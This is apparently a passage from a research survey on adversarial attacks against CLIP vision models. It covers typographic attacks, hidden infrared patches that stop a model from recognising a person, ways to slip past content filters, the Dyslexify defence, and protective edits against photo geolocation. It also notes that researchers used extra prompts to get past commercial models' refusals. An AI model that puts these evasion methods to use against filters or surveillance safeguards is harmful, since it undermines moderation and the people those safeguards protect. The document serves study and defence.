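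CLIP's results support part of this reply. Standard CLIP fails completely at 2/255, and most of the larger changes researchers have tried also fool it often. But "not robust anywhere" is too strong. Gradient attacks at 8/255 reduce both an ordinary ResNet-50 and CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder to about 0% accuracy, but CLIP scores higher than the ordinary model on ImageNet-R (60.5% versus 35.1%) and ImageNet-Sketch (35.5% versus 22.2%). Wang, Jia and colleagues warn that overlap between CLIP's training data and such test sets may explain part of this advantage. Neither set contains images designed to fool a model, but the advantage matters to a user who expects unusual pictures and few attackers.

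Passing the small-budget test doesn't guarantee safety either. FARE-2 resists faint patterns but not visible patches, and robust CLIP models did worse than standard CLIP on photographs with misleading words attached. Passing the test is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for a defence, but a poor way to choose a model for a system whose users can write on their pictures.

### Why written words fool CLIP

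CLIP's training pictures often contain words that also appear in their captions, such as the name on a shop sign, so CLIP learned to read as well as to recognise objects. If someone writes "goose" on a picture of a cat, the image embedding moves towards "a photo of a goose". Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with first describing the effect, using handwritten labels on objects.

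Wang, Jia and colleagues built a large test of the effect, ImageNet-T. On every photograph in ImageNet's validation set, they wrote the name of a randomly chosen wrong class in eight random places. On average, CLIP's robustness was 34.7% lower than that of standard ImageNet classifiers. CLIP's ability to read probably explains most of the gap, because the writing covers just as much of the object for the standard classifiers.

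This test involves no optimisation, so an attacker who tried several words, sizes and positions and kept the most effective combination would probably cause more misclassifications.

Handwritten and printed words also work as attacks in real scenes. On SCAM, which *Not What You Asked For* describes as the largest real-world typographic dataset, the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26%. The SceneTAP attack uses a language model to choose words and positions that suit the scene, so that the text looks natural to people. This would help an attacker who has to avoid suspicion.

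### Dyslexify: making CLIP ignore text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how written words reach CLIP's output and then blocked the route. A vision transformer divides a picture into small squares. Components called attention heads carry information from the squares to the class token, an extra vector that becomes the image embedding. Information about the object builds up gradually across the layers, but information about the written word appears abruptly in the second half of the network.

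Dyslexify finds the heads responsible and switches them off:

1. Add text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measure how much of each head's attention to the picture falls on the text.
2. Rank the heads by this share.
3. Starting from the top, block each head from writing to the class token, and keep the block only if accuracy on pictures with misleading text improves.
4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

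Dyslexify needs no training and switches off at most 10.1% of the attention heads. In one example, a picture of a firearm had the word "banana" on it, and the original model gave "banana" a probability of 96.8% and "firearm" 3.2%. Dyslexify raised the probability of "firearm" to 75.4%. Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions. Added text lowered its accuracy by up to 22%, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.3%.

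*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on five OpenCLIP models. Defense-Prefix leaves the image encoder unchanged and adds a learned token to the class descriptions. The paper's own method switches off heads, as Dyslexify does, but chooses them by splitting each head's output into simpler features and measuring how strongly text drives those features. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

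| Defence | No added text | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Liu, Ye and colleagues | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The first three attack sets contain photographs of real objects with misleading labels. For the fourth, Liu, Ye and colleagues used an AI image editor to add more varied text to ImageNet pictures.

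The newer method's lead over Dyslexify may be smaller than it appears in the table. In their own tests, Hufe and colleagues used more data to choose the heads, and Dyslexify averaged 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the first three sets, slightly ahead of the newer method on PAINT. Dyslexify's benefit also varied between models, from 9 to 31 points on Disentangling.

With these defences, the models still mislabel about a quarter to a third of the attacked pictures in most tests. Dyslexify also protects only the class token. LLaVA and similar systems use the individual squares as well, so the words in a picture can still affect them. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports substantial gains from a related method in several such systems.

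Hufe and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to Dyslexify. They consider such a test infeasible because typographic attacks don't allow gradient optimisation. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions on the defended model and keep whatever worked. Dyslexify also makes CLIP worse at using text when a task depends on it. For example, a moderation system may need the attention heads that Dyslexify switches off to understand an abusive caption on an otherwise harmless picture.

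### Patches that a person can wear

A printed label is one kind of physical patch. Others use shapes or colours that mean nothing to people. The projected triangle of light has a similar effect without touching the object.

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, April 2026) presents an infrared patch designed to stop CLIP from recognising a person. The researchers attacked CLIP models that they had fine-tuned on infrared images. Infrared cameras record heat and blur fine detail, so the patch consists of a few thick, curved lines on a five-by-five grid. An evolutionary search tested 50 designs in each of 100 rounds, favouring those that moved the image embedding away from the usual range for people, even under simulated cloth-like warping and changes of viewpoint.

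The search for a patch needs the image embeddings but not the model's weights. Many online services don't return embeddings, so an attacker would probably need a copy of the encoder. Once the attacker finds a patch, it works on many images.

In edited images, the patch made OpenAI's ViT-L/14 miss the person 94.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for Meta-CLIP's ViT-L/14. The two encoders have the same architecture, so an attacker needs to know more than the model's size.

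For the physical trial, Hu, Dong and colleagues attached cold packs to an inner garment and covered them with an outer one. The patch was visible to the infrared camera but hidden from people nearby. CLIP failed to recognise the wearer in about 71% of frames indoors, at distances of 6 to 11 metres, and 74% outdoors, at 8 to 13 metres. The indoor and outdoor videos lasted 80 to 90 seconds each, and the researchers sampled three frames per second, so each percentage comes from at most about 270 closely related frames.

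### Where a wrong label has consequences

Hufe and colleagues list content moderation, healthcare and remote sensing among CLIP's uses. Fooling CLIP would bring different benefits in different systems:

- **Content filters:** An uploader wants a forbidden picture to pass while its audience can still see what it shows. A misleading word, a crop or a colour change may be enough.
- **Image search:** A seller could write a popular search term on a product photograph to raise its similarity to that search.
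- **Dataset filtering:** The builders of LAION-5B used CLIP to discard web pictures that didn't match their captions. Someone who wants an unsuitable picture included could write part of the caption on it.

ImageNet success rates don't directly predict success in these systems. A filter may only decide whether to block a picture, so making it confuse two breeds of dog wouldn't help the attacker. Real systems may also combine CLIP with text recognition, account history or human review. But an attacker who can keep uploading new versions needs only one to get through.

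Few cases of real evasion are publicly documented. Gilmer and colleagues describe video pirates, and Kang and colleagues describe online advertisers who alter pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers. The second case shows that real attackers sometimes use pixel changes, though not necessarily small ones. Neither example involves CLIP.

The lack of known cases doesn't show that CLIP filters are safe. Companies have little reason to publish their failures, and nobody can tell from a cropped or recoloured picture alone whether the uploader was trying to fool a classifier.

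### Using these images for protection

Some people have good reasons to fool a vision model. AI systems can use clues such as plants and buildings to work out where someone took an ordinary photograph, which could help a stalker. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) edit photographs with Stable Diffusion to prevent this.

The attack uses GeoCLIP, a relative of CLIP that matches photographs to GPS coordinates. At each denoising step, it decodes the unfinished picture, measures its similarity to a false location, and adjusts the latent to increase that similarity. Other terms keep the picture smooth and its edges in place. Three expert judges rated the results above 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity to the originals.

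Wang, Li and colleagues tested the edited pictures on five commercial models that the program hadn't used. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 additional prompts designed to get past their refusals. The table shows how often each model's guess fell within a given distance of the true location for everyday photographs of private places with people in view.

| Model | Within 1 km, original | Within 1 km, edited | Within 200 km, original | Within 200 km, edited |
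|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 2.3% | 89.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 4.3% | 86.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 2.3% | 80.0% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 3.0% | 98.6% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 51.4% |

The edits hide the street where a photo was taken much better than they hide the region. Editing each picture takes about 122 seconds and 2.67 GB of graphics memory, which is practical for one person's photos but would require a lot of computing power for a large social network.

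The protection survived resizing and JPEG compression, but diffusion purification removed much of it. On a subset of the edited pictures, purification reduced GPT-5's average location error from 194 km to 50 km, compared with 20 km for the originals. Diffusion edits can therefore look natural and still contain patterns that purification removes.

Writing a false place name on the photograph would take less effort. Wang, Li and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because a stalker could defeat it by cropping or resizing the picture. An automatic filter may not do this, so the writing could work better against a filter than against a determined person.

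Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA*, use generated images to keep bots out of websites. A language model expands a class name into a scene description, and a diffusion model draws the scene while gradients from several classifiers push the image towards a wrong label. They report a success rate of nearly 99.4% against a classifier they hadn't used to make the images.

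Gilmer and colleagues ask who moves first in any attack. Both kinds of protection have a weakness here, because the images are released first and an opponent can then adapt to them. A bot operator can collect the CAPTCHA images, pay people to label them and train a new classifier on them. The website can respond with new images, but someone who has posted an edited photograph may not be able to respond, because a stalker can save a copy and try again with a better model years later.
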